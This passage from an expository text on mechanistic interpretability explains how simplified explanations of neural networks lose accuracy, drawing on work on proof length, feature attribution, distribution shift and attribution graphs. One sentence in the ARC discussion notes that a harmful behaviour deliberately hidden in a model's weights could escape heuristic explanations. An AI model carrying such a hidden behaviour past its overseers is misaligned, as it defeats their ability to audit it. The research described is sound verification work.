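For the hardest functions, the length of an accurate explanation does grow exponentially with the number of inputs. To construct such a function, we can scale each input from 0 to 1, divide the space of applicants into cells with sides of 0.2, and toss a coin for each cell. The toss decides whether the score rises or falls by 0.1 at the cell's centre, and the change slopes back to zero at the edges. An explanation whose error stays below 0.1 must get the direction of every change right, so it must contain the result of every toss. That is 25 tosses with two inputs and almost 9.8 million with ten. Simple formulas avoid this growth because they contain no coin tosses, but nobody can tell from the number of inputs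 alone whether a network has learned a simple function or a hard one.

Rao also proves that, beyond some length, each extra bit of explanation brings no more improvement than the one before, because the error stays at zero once the explanation is as long as the model's shortest program. Shorter explanations don't always follow this pattern. They do for the bank's network, where the first 35 bits added to "refuse everyone" remove 37.5 percentage points of error and the next 63 bits remove only 6.25. But if a model approves applicants with an even number of "yes" answers, a branch of a decision tree must include all ten questions before it can do better than chance. Half of the full tree takes about half the bits and leaves half the error, so the returns don't diminish.

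### Three possibilities for decision trees

Decision trees allow a more precise answer, because their depth is easy to count. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied how deep a tree must be to imitate a yes-or-no classifier when it can ask only questions of a chosen simple kind. They require the tree to work for any input distribution. One might expect the depth to grow slowly for some classifiers and quickly for others as the allowed error shrinks, but they proved that there are only three possibilities:

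- For some input distribution, no tree gets the error below a certain level.
- A tree can reach any accuracy on any distribution, but no general limit on its depth exists.
- One fixed depth is enough for every accuracy and every distribution.

In their example, the task is to separate a ball from its surroundings using a tree that makes flat cuts, known as half-spaces. In two dimensions, this means separating a disc from the rest of the plane with straight lines.

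If the tree can use only vertical lines, it can separate points only by how far left or right they are. It must therefore classify the centre of the disc the same way as a point directly above it, outside the disc. If those two points are equally common, every such tree is wrong about them half the time.

If the tree can use lines at any angle, it can surround the disc with a polygon, and more sides give a better fit. But for any fixed number of sides, the points could all lie in a thin ring around the disc's edge, where the polygon fits poorly. The thinner the ring, the more sides the tree needs, so no fixed depth is enough for every distribution of points.

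Now suppose that no points fall in a narrow gap just outside the disc. A polygon whose boundary stays within the gap makes no errors. If the disc has a radius of 1, eight sides are enough for a gap 0.1 wide, and 23 for a gap 0.01 wide. The depth depends on the width of the gap, but not on how the points are distributed on either side of it.

The reason there is nothing in between is that many weak trees can combine into one that is almost perfect. Suppose trees of some depth d can always beat a coin toss by a fixed margin, whatever the distribution. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

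1. By a theorem from game theory, there is a random mixture of these trees that gives the right verdict more than half the time on every single input in a finite sample.
2. A fixed number r of trees from the mixture is then enough for their majority vote to be right on the whole sample.
3. Attaching these trees end to end, so that each endpoint of one leads into the next, gives a single tree of depth at most r × d that takes the vote.
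4. A large enough sample represents the full distribution as accurately as anyone wants, and r doesn't depend on the sample's size.

For the case where no depth d guarantees even a small advantage over a coin toss, Bressan and colleagues combine the difficult distributions into a single distribution for which no depth limit is enough.

Step 2 requires a limit on how many points the questions can split in every possible way. Straight lines, for example, can do this to three points but never to four. Without such a limit, the depth may grow with the logarithm of 1/error, so each halving of the error adds at most a fixed number of questions. Bressan and colleagues don't know whether that growth is ever necessary.

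The fixed depth in the theorem can be enormous. In a network of ReLU units, each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. A tree can test the units in order, because once it is known which earlier units are active, a flat cut determines whether the next one is. A yes-or-no network with 1,000 units therefore has an exact tree with at most 1,001 tests on any path. Although this is the most favourable of the three possibilities, nobody could read the tree, which might have an astronomical number of endpoints.

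Even at a fixed depth, different levels of accuracy can require different trees. Bressan and colleagues describe a case where a tree with a single question can reach any desired accuracy, but the question has to change with the level of accuracy. They leave open how to find the trees and how long the search would take.

### Certified accuracy and the length of a proof

The results so far concern whole classes of functions. A researcher can test an explanation of a particular network by using it to prove something about that network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a good explanation should shorten a proof of the network's accuracy, much as knowing the pattern in a table makes it unnecessary to check every row.

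Researchers trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time. The researchers examined the weights and found that the networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4.

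They then wrote 102 proof strategies. Each one consists of a calculation that uses a network's weights to find a lower bound on its accuracy, and a mathematical argument that the bound is always valid. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The table shows average results for the 151 networks. Its last column shows how many free parameters the explanation leaves for the calculation to fill in.

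| Proof strategy | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.999 | 2³⁰ |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Check pairs of numbers and assume the worst about the rest | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |

The brute-force proof in the top row uses no explanation and takes about 140 trillion operations to cover almost 16.8 million inputs. The proof in the middle row relies on knowing how attention works. Gross and colleagues showed that if a network is right on simplified lists that contain only the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other number, it is also right on lists that mix several other numbers. This result makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the certified accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next reduction is a much worse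 trade-off, because making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the certified accuracy by 25 points.

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the accuracy that the researchers can guarantee without checking more cases falls. Part of this loss comes from the method of proof. A simple version of the shortest proof certified an accuracy of only 0.349 because it combined worst cases that can't happen together, such as one where a certain number is small and another where the same number is large. Handling the average effect of that number separately doubled the certified accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

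One simplified explanation treats attention as depending only on the size of each number. Among proofs of similar length, those for networks that fit this explanation more closely tended to certify a higher accuracy.

Short proofs are most valuable when brute force is infeasible. Checking every list of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The method that checks lists with at most three different numbers took under two minutes and certified an accuracy of at least 88.4%. The true accuracy, estimated by sampling, was about 99.5%.

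### Why unexplained noise is so costly

Every explanation leaves part of the model unexplained, such as small weights that follow no visible pattern. Researchers usually call this part noise and ignore it. In a proof, they have to assume that the noise does as much damage as it could, because they can't show that it does less.

Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points and 100 unexplained parts of the network each add or subtract 0.1. If the signs are random, the parts mostly cancel, and the chance that they wipe out the lead is about three in ten million. In the worst case, all 100 subtract, removing 10 points. A proof based only on the size of each part's effect can't certify this answer, even though the network almost never gets it wrong.

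The problem gets worse when noisy parts feed into one another. Gross and colleagues could replace the combined attention weights with a simple pattern and lose very little. But when they simplified each of the matrices that make up those weights and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof gave no useful guarantee. They suspect there is often no short, readable reason why noise cancels out.

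This strictness can also expose an incomplete explanation. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. A proof based on one of two earlier accounts of how such networks work could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of the 100 networks. A proof based on the paper's new, more detailed explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and ran about three times faster than brute force.

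For roughly half the networks, the new explanation also certified 0%. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks didn't work the way the explanation described. Tests that intervene on a network's internal activity had missed this kind of problem. Such tests still seemed to support the older account when the researchers ran them on a network it couldn't fit. But the researchers warn that a bad result from a proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, since a cleverer proof might do better.

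*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows the gap between certified and real error more clearly. It studies networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. The researchers found that one layer works like the calculus method of approximating the area under a curve with rectangles, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. Checking every input showed that this approximation is off by 3 to 5%, but the quick proof could guarantee only an error of at most 48 to 70%. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to not fully understanding how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

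### Attempts to reach language models

Until recently, somebody had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to build them automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers of a model with one set of features. The proof adds up the error layer by layer. If the error bound entering a layer is ε, the layer can multiply errors by at most K, and the features describe the layer's own step with an error of at most η, then:

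new error bound = K × ε + η

With K = 2 and η = 0.01, the bound after ten layers is already about 10. In the small story-writing model the researchers studied, the method gave meaningful bounds for single layers of neurons but not for the whole model.

The researchers also trained crosscoders to make each neuron depend mostly on one feature, which would simplify the proofs. The strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Raising it to 80% increased that error by about 20%, but in the layer they examined most closely, the reconstruction then preserved only half as much of the language model's performance as before. The apparent loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on which error is measured.

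*BlockCert* (2025) studies a larger model, TinyLlama. It builds a surrogate for each block of layers and records the surrogate's error in a certificate. A computer-checked theorem combines these errors into a limit on the error of the whole model. The assembled surrogate predicted a set of difficult prompts almost exactly as well as the original. However, the block errors were measured on particular inputs, and the theorem guarantees the limit only if they hold for every input, which nobody has proved.

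*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the strict guarantee but gives up on covering all inputs. Its method starts from one input and certifies statements about attention, such as which words receive the most, for every small change within a set range. That could help an engineer investigating a single bad answer, but even many such certificates would not explain the model as a whole.

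The Alignment Research Center, which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* recommends assuming that noise is random unless someone points out a pattern in it. People reason this way when they expect about a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, although nobody has proved it. For the networks that pick the largest number, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. However, its conclusions are only provisional. If somebody had deliberately hidden a harmful behaviour in the weights, the assumption of randomness would be wrong about that behaviour unless the search for patterns had found it.

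### One score for length and errors

One way to choose between a short explanation with many errors and a longer one with few is to add the length of each explanation to the length of a list of its exceptions, then pick the one with the smaller total. This total is the number of bits needed to rebuild the model's behaviour exactly. Statisticians call this method minimum description length.

For a table of N rows, encoding the exceptions efficiently takes about N × H(e) bits, where e is the share of wrong rows. The first two explanations below are invented, and the others describe the bank's network.

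| Explanation | Own length | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bits, wrong on 5% of rows | 200 | 293 | 493 |
| 50 bits, wrong on 20% of rows | 50 | 739 | 789 |
| "Refuse everyone" | 2 | 1,012 | 1,014 |
| Three-question tree | 37 | 345 | 382 |
| Exact tree | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The 200-bit explanation is better than the 50-bit one because its extra 150 bits shorten the list of exceptions by 446 bits. For the bank's network, the exact tree is clearly the best because its extra 63 bits describe the pattern behind all 64 exceptions, which then don't need to be listed.

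A table filled in by coin flips can't score much below 1,024 bits, whatever the explanation. With 10% errors, the best description takes 544 bits and its exceptions take the other 480. So a total well below 1,024 is evidence that an explanation captures a real pattern. But the comparison is fair only if every explanation uses the same code. For example, listing 51 exceptions by their ten-bit row numbers would take 510 bits instead of 293.

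ARC uses a similar total, which it calls surprise accounting, to score explanations that are not proofs. Its example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE in all 256 possible cases. With no explanation, the total is 256 bits of surprise, one for each case. The circuit's last step is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Pointing this out takes 1 bit and reduces the total to about 107. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit computes the exact opposite of the other half, so one of the two is always TRUE. Describing that pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

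The main weakness of a combined score is that it counts all errors alike. The three-question tree's 64 errors all concern young renters. A tree of the same length with 64 errors scattered across all ages would get the same score. An auditor looking for age discrimination would much prefer the scattered errors, and might accept twice as many of them.

The bank could assign more bits to serious errors or to common applicants. Someone would then have to choose the weights, a problem disclosure indexes also have, and the total would no longer be an actual length. The total also wouldn't measure whether a person could follow the explanation.

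### Virtues that a total leaves out

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, take a broader approach. They were responding partly to the two incompatible accounts of the networks that combine rearrangements, because researchers had no agreed grounds for preferring one. Drawing on the philosophy of science, they list properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Here are the main ones, applied to the bank:

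| Virtue | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the observed data probable | The three-question rule fits 93.75% of rows |
| Precision | It rules out a lot of what could have happened | "Some people get loans" rules out almost nothing |
| Unification | It connects separate observations | One exception covers 64 refusals |
| Simplicity | It has few parts, a short description or a short program | The rule takes 37 bits as a tree |
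| Fruitfulness | It works on data that were not available when somebody devised it | The rule does badly at a branch beside a university |
| Falsifiability | It makes predictions that a test could contradict | One refusal of someone with two favourable answers contradicts the rule |
| Being hard to vary | Small changes make it worse | Dropping the question about income ruins the rule |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles | A rule about one bank's network appeals to none |

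They also require an explanation to be free of contradictions and to trace the causal steps inside the network. The three-question rule fails the second requirement, however well it predicts, because it describes only inputs and outputs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most of the virtues a formula. Unification, for example, depends on how much more probable several observations are together under an explanation than they would be if they were independent. Suppose an explanation states only that the network treats two applicants identically. Each applicant still has a one-half chance of approval, but the chance that both are approved is one half instead of one quarter, a gain of one bit.

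They consider compact proofs promising because they take many of the virtues into account, whereas other methods often neglect simplicity and unification. Jaburi had also worked on the proofs about rearrangements, so their judgment is not neutral, but the reasoning is fair. The method favors explanations that are both accurate and brief, and the proof has to deal with whatever the explanation leaves out.

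The list has no weights, so two people can agree on every virtue and still rank explanations differently. Some of the virtues also overlap with the combined score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small change increases this quantity:

log(accuracy) − complexity

Measured in bits, this is the combined score with its sign reversed, so an explanation is hard to vary when no small edit improves the total. This criterion can favour an incomplete explanation. Adding only "under 25" to the three-question rule, or only "under 25 and rents", corrects no more rows than it makes wrong. The total improves only when all three conditions of the exception are included. Someone improving the rule one question at a time would stop at 382 bits and never reach the exact tree at 100 bits.

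## What do simplified explanations leave out?

Simplified explanations tend to leave out how a model's inputs combine, how the model behaves on rare or unfamiliar inputs, and part of the calculation inside the network. An error count measures how often an explanation is wrong but doesn't identify what it leaves out.

### One score per input

An explanation that gives each input a single importance score can't describe a rule in which the effect of one input depends on another.

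Suppose a bank's software flags a joint loan application if exactly one of the two partners has signed it. An application with both signatures is complete, and one with no signatures is still a draft, so the software flags neither.

No points system can reproduce this rule. Suppose the two signatures are worth a and b points, and the software flags any application with more than t points. A draft scores zero and isn't flagged, so t can't be negative. An application with only one signature is flagged, whichever signature it is, so a and b must both be greater than t. But then a + b is also greater than t, and the software would flag complete applications too.

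SHAP, a widely used scoring method, has the same problem. It starts from a comparison case, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change that each input causes. For a complete application with both signatures, the comparison case could be an unsigned draft. Adding the first signature raises the flag, a change of +1, and adding the second removes it, a change of −1. Each signature comes first in half the orders, so both score zero, even though removing either one from the complete application would raise the flag.

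The scores also depend on what SHAP compares the application with. If it uses all four combinations of signatures, equally weighted, each signature on a complete application scores −0.25. On an application that only the first partner has signed, that partner's signature scores +0.25.

### Importance scores and "what if" questions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such failures go well beyond unusual rules. Their theorem covers every scoring method with two properties:

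- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output over the comparison cases.
- Linearity: if the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the comparison case to the actual one. A positive score doesn't mean that raising the input would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the input makes no difference, though people often read the scores this way.

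Suppose a bank uses a model that scores applicants from 0 to 1 on income alone. An applicant who earns 50,000 a year gets 0.5, and the average over the comparison cases is 0.3. Completeness requires the importance values of all inputs to add up to the difference between these scores, so income, the only input, gets +0.2. But the model's score could be either rising or falling with income around 50,000, as long as the comparison average is still 0.3. The applicant therefore can't tell from the +0.2 whether a higher income would help.

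Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a flexible model can combine any behaviour near the applicant's actual income with any importance score. They prove this by adjusting the model's output at incomes far from the applicant's until the score reaches the chosen value.

Now suppose someone uses the score to judge whether the output rises or falls with income. Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising a rising model and specificity the chance of recognising a falling one, each for the model on which the judgement does worst. Then:

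sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in the worst case the score is no better than a coin toss.

The theorem requires inputs that vary continuously, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for inputs with more than a few distinct values. Some comparison cases must lie outside the range of changes the user cares about. The class of models must also be flexible enough to include functions made of straight pieces with sharp bends, a condition that ordinary neural networks meet. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which the scores give the right answer.

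A worst case may be rare in practice, so the researchers also tested typical models. The sign of the score was wrong between a quarter and a half of the time for a family of simple curves with randomly chosen shapes. They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including credit approval, wine and handwritten digits. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test of which way to change an input or whether the input mattered. LIME and the gradient (the slope of the output at the actual input) sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images. These experiments are a better reason for caution than the theorem, because nobody designed the networks to mislead.

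Some questions still have reliable answers. The gradient correctly shows the effect of a small enough change. For larger changes, a user can run the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output can never change by more than the input does, and the user wants to know whether raising one input by up to 0.05 can move the output by at least 0.01. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random tries detect such an effect with a probability of about 92%. Testing ten inputs together takes roughly 20,000 tries to exceed 90%. A borrower's question about income therefore takes only a few tries to answer, but the number needed grows quickly when the user searches for combinations of changes.

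*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the language Lean, that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. This is because equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. If everyone with a regular income also has a salary account, one training run may produce a network that uses income and the next a network that uses the account. A ranking that matches each network will then change when the bank retrains, and a ranking that stays the same will be wrong about one of the networks. The bank can avoid both problems only by not ranking either input above the other, which leaves the ranking incomplete.

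### Explanations that change when an input disappears

*Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) studies methods such as SHAP and LIME, which explain a system's output by removing inputs. In its example, an AI system recommends 4 units of insulin for a patient with three positive test results, A, B and C, and explains the dose by giving them weights of 1, 1 and 2. The doctor asks what the dose would be without C. Based on the weights, it would be 2 units, but the system recommends 3 and now gives A and B weights of 1.5 each.

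Zhang and colleagues prove that an explanation method for a complex model can't have all three of these properties:

- Interpretability: every explanation comes from an agreed set of simple functions.
- Consistency: the method gives the same function whichever inputs are present.
- Efficiency: the function's output equals the model's output for the case it explains.

A single function that matched the model in every case would be the model's own function, which by assumption isn't simple. Like Rao's complexity theorem, this follows almost directly from the definitions. It is still a useful warning for the doctor, because SHAP guarantees that the weights add up correctly only for the patient's actual results.

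Zhang and colleagues suggest giving up exact agreement to keep the explanation simple and consistent. The user first chooses which kinds of terms are readable, such as single inputs and products of two inputs. The method then estimates those terms as accurately as possible and leaves out the rest. They call an explanation "truthful" if it gets every readable term right.

An explanation can be truthful in this sense and useless. If only single inputs count as readable, the truthful account of the signature rule is that every application gets half a flag. Allowing products solves this. If x₁ and x₂ are 1 for a signature and −1 for a missing one, the rule is exactly:

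flag = (1 − x₁x₂) / 2

The bank's ten-question loan network is harder to capture in this way:

| Readable terms | Number available | Share of the network's variation covered |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 10 | 63% |
| Singles and pairs | 55 | 71% |
| Singles, pairs and triples | 175 | 96% |

An exact formula would include a product of all six relevant answers, which would be hard to interpret. The decision tree for the same network is also exact but much easier to read, so how much a simplified explanation loses depends on its format as well as on the model.

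Algorithms based on this approach had errors up to 31.8 times smaller than other methods when tested on film reviews and photographs with missing inputs. The best of them allow a little inconsistency by using a few different explanations instead of one.

### Good agreement on familiar inputs only

An explanation that captures every combination in the training data can still fail on new kinds of input. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers that had learned to close brackets. The training strings used 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep, and the networks had to choose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

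The networks had two layers, and the second used attention to find the partner. It compared a list of numbers for the current position, called a query, with a similar list for each earlier position, called a key, and attended most to the best match. Researchers often simplify these lists to see what a network attends to. Friedman and colleagues did so in two common ways, using 1,000 training strings. Dimensionality reduction keeps only the few directions in which the lists vary most. Clustering replaces each list with the nearest of a small number of typical ones.

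They then ran the simplified networks on three kinds of string:

| Test strings | Original network | Network with reduced dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns with different bracket types | Always right | Nearly 100% agreement with the original, using only four dimensions |
| New patterns | Almost always right | Considerably less agreement |
| Deeper nesting than in training | Right about 75% of the time | With eight dimensions, often wrong at depths 11 and 12, where the original is right |

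Clustering produced the same kind of gap, so someone who studied either simplified version would underestimate how well the network handles new strings. The simplified lists seem to preserve coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lose finer details. The coarse information is usually enough for familiar strings.

Another simplification made the opposite error. The researchers replaced the second layer's spread of attention with attention to the best match alone, which requires no data. The simplified network agreed well with the original on familiar and new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting. There, the original sometimes picked out the right bracket but gave too much attention to others. An engineer relying on the simplified version would expect correct answers that the original fails to give.

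The effect also appeared in slightly larger transformers trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. Simplifying one attention head at a time changed more of their correct predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gaps were largest for closing brackets and repeating earlier names. When one head that seems to copy earlier text was reduced to 16 dimensions, predictions on repeated words agreed with the original model's 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in another language. But Java functions with deeper nesting showed no noticeable gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket.

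Friedman and colleagues call a simplification "faithful" when its outputs or attention match the original's, and the percentages here measure fidelity. The experiments involved small networks and changed one part at a time, so they don't establish how large the gap is in a commercial language model. They do show that a high fidelity score on familiar text is poor evidence of fidelity on other text. Using a wider range of examples to build the simplification might help, but dimensionality reduction can still discard a weak signal inside the network that matters on new inputs.

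### How a small shift exposes errors

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, worked out how much harm a change in the inputs can do. The theorem compares the loss of an explanation, used as a predictor, with the loss of a "ground-truth model". Suppose their average losses on the usual inputs differ by at most 0.01. Suppose also that in some region the explanation's loss is higher by an average of at least 0.5. If 10% of the inputs now come from that region and the other 90% follow the usual pattern, the explanation's excess loss is at least:

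0.1 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.04

In general, the excess is at least λδ − ε₀, where λ is the size of the shift, δ is the average excess in the region of error and ε₀ is the initial gap. The term λδ is that region's contribution to the excess, and subtracting ε₀ allows for the explanation having done slightly better than the model on the usual inputs. In the same example, guaranteeing an excess of 0.1 would require a shift of 22%. A shift of this kind reduced the three-question loan rule's fidelity at the branch beside a university.

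The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the explanation is systematically wrong in some region of inputs that can occur, and that the inputs shift straight towards that region. A shift of the same size in another direction could leave the explanation just as accurate or even improve it. Li's ground-truth model represents the real relationships in the data, not necessarily the AI system that needs explaining, and Li uses "faithfulness" and "fidelity" to mean closeness to those relationships. The same arithmetic applies if an AI system replaces the ground truth.

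Li concludes that people should combine many explanations instead of trusting one. Combining them can reduce errors that the explanations don't share. But the combination is itself an explanation, so the theorem applies to it too if it is systematically wrong somewhere.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Studying a network on familiar inputs can sometimes reveal how it will treat new ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires correct nesting. The rules disagree on strings like "())(", which has equal numbers but closes a bracket before opening it. The networks saw no such strings in training.

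The researchers looked at where each network attended at the end of a familiar string. In some networks, an attention head distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. But only 68% of the networks that mostly followed the rule had such a head, so the method missed the rest.

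Looking inside a network can help predict the rule it learned when its combination of training settings is unfamiliar. For networks trained in familiar ways, the settings predicted the rule better than the attention heads did, with an AUC of 0.95 against 0.85. But when the researchers held out every network with a particular combination of depth and regularization, the settings' AUC fell to 0.54, barely better than guessing, while the heads still reached 0.73. A similar signal worked for 79 language models that turn English statements into questions.

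The attention heads predicted the nesting rule without necessarily producing it. Forcing a network to spread its attention evenly weakened the rule in networks with one type of head and strengthened it in networks with another. An account in which the second type carries out the rule would predict well but be unfaithful. The same change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but had substantial effects on new strings. Deletion tests on familiar data can therefore miss parts of a network that matter on new data.

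Some behaviour may not appear at all in a network's outputs on familiar inputs. Eighteen of the one-layer networks judged new strings by their first bracket, a shortcut that would have failed on the training data, so no surrogate built from their answers to familiar strings would have included it.

This is evidence that internal explanations can be useful outside their original data. But Li and colleagues knew the two likely rules in advance and could compare hundreds of networks, advantages that an engineer with one large model usually lacks.

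### Adapting an explanation to new text

Another option is to adjust an explanation that fits new inputs badly. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for sparse autoencoders and related tools in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*. In these tools, each feature adds activity in its own direction. On new kinds of text, the model makes more use of directions that the old features cover poorly.

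The method rotates the features towards the directions the model uses on the new text, then refits them to match the model's activity more closely. It doesn't change which features are active. It needs about 2,000 samples of activity and takes half a second for GPT-2.

Lim and colleagues measured how much GPT-2's loss changed when a description replaced part of its internal activity. On prompts that tend to provoke false statements, the change fell from 0.0473 to 0.0014. It fell much less for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.0652 to 0.0602. Rotating the features without refitting them worsened the result on one test, so matching the directions isn't enough.

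A feature's label may also become inaccurate when the feature stays as active as before but its effect on the model changes. The method needs samples of the new text, so it can't help predict what a model will do with inputs nobody has collected.

### What a sparse autoencoder misses

The remaining loss occurs inside the network, even on familiar inputs. A sparse autoencoder takes the activity h at one point in a model and processes it as follows:

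1. An encoder calculates the strength of thousands or millions of possible features.
2. It sets all but a few of them to zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each remaining feature by its direction and adds the results to get a reconstruction, ĥ.

Whatever the reconstruction misses, h − ĥ, is the error. Researchers can label the features, but the error has no label.

One measure of the loss is the share of variance unexplained, which is the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the activity from its mean. If these are 27 and 100, the features leave 27% of the variance unexplained.

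A large error might not matter to the model's output, so researchers also run the model with ĥ in place of h and measure its loss. The share of loss recovered is:

(loss with h removed − loss with ĥ) / (loss with h removed − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.5, and removing the activity by setting it to zero raises the loss to 8. The reconstruction then recovers 4.5 / 5 = 90% of the increase. If replacing the activity with its average raises the loss only to 5, the same reconstruction recovers 1.5 / 2 = 75%. As with circuit scores, the percentage means little without a definition of removal. Lim and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the change in loss directly.

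### Replacement models and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes a model's activity at one point, but engineers often want to know how one step of the calculation leads to the next. A transcoder is a similar network that imitates one of these steps. It takes the input to a block of the model's neurons and predicts the block's output using a few readable features.

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced a language model's neurons with features from cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to every later layer. The result is a replacement model, a copy of the network with simpler parts. The largest one for an 18-layer language model had 10 million features, and its most likely next word or part of a word matched the original's on 50% of test prompts.

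The test was harder than ordinary text because the researchers kept only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is a weak basis for explaining a particular answer. Its errors also build up across layers, because after the first layers the transcoder receives activity that is already slightly wrong and so unlike the activity it was trained on.

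The researchers therefore build a second, local replacement for each prompt. They record the error at every layer and word, then add it back as a fixed number. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same technique, defines this error as the block's real output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. If a block outputs 10 and the features account for 7, an error node supplies the other 3.

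With these corrections, the local replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match is no evidence for the explanation, because the corrections would make any transcoder match, however bad. If the prompt changes, the 3 stays the same, whatever the real block would have done. The readable features also can't reproduce the model's behavior without the part they leave unexplained. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that in a related method based on autoencoders, removing the error nodes, which hold that unexplained part, from the model's main stream of activity severely disrupts the model.

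An attribution graph is a map of the local replacement. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The weight of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the less influential parts. With the default settings, this leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain.

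One of Anthropic's graphs shows how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". It contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, and from there to the answer. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, and the method records where the model attends without explaining why. The graph therefore shows which information moved between words, but not why it moved.

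The researchers tested whether the original model works as the graphs suggest by changing individual features in it and comparing the effects with the graphs' predictions. The effects were generally of the kind predicted, with some deviations.

### How much of a graph consists of errors?

Two scores measure how much of an attribution graph comes from errors. The completeness score is the average share of the arrow weight entering each node that comes from words or features, with more influential nodes counting more. The replacement score is the share of total path weight, from the prompt to the output, carried by paths that contain no errors.

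Suppose a path has three steps, and at each step 90% of the weight comes from readable nodes and 10% from an error. Completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, because it counts a path only if every step is free of error. An explanation can therefore have a high completeness score and still leave a large gap in the account from beginning to end.

*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The features leave 20 to 30% of the variance unexplained. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 and completeness of 0.902 for the larger Qwen3-8B, with 27% of the variance unexplained. These figures are hard to compare because the models and prompts differ, but in Qwen3-8B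 more than a third of the weight of complete paths still passed through errors.

The average also doesn't show that the errors are largest in the middle layers. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed ten active features in each of Qwen's 36 layers, the unexplained share was about 5 to 12% in the first few layers and under 4% in the last, but more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. Their method lets the transcoder use more of its features in the difficult layers. This lowered the unexplained share there by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points and raised it slightly in the last nine layers.

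### Would larger replacements remove the errors?

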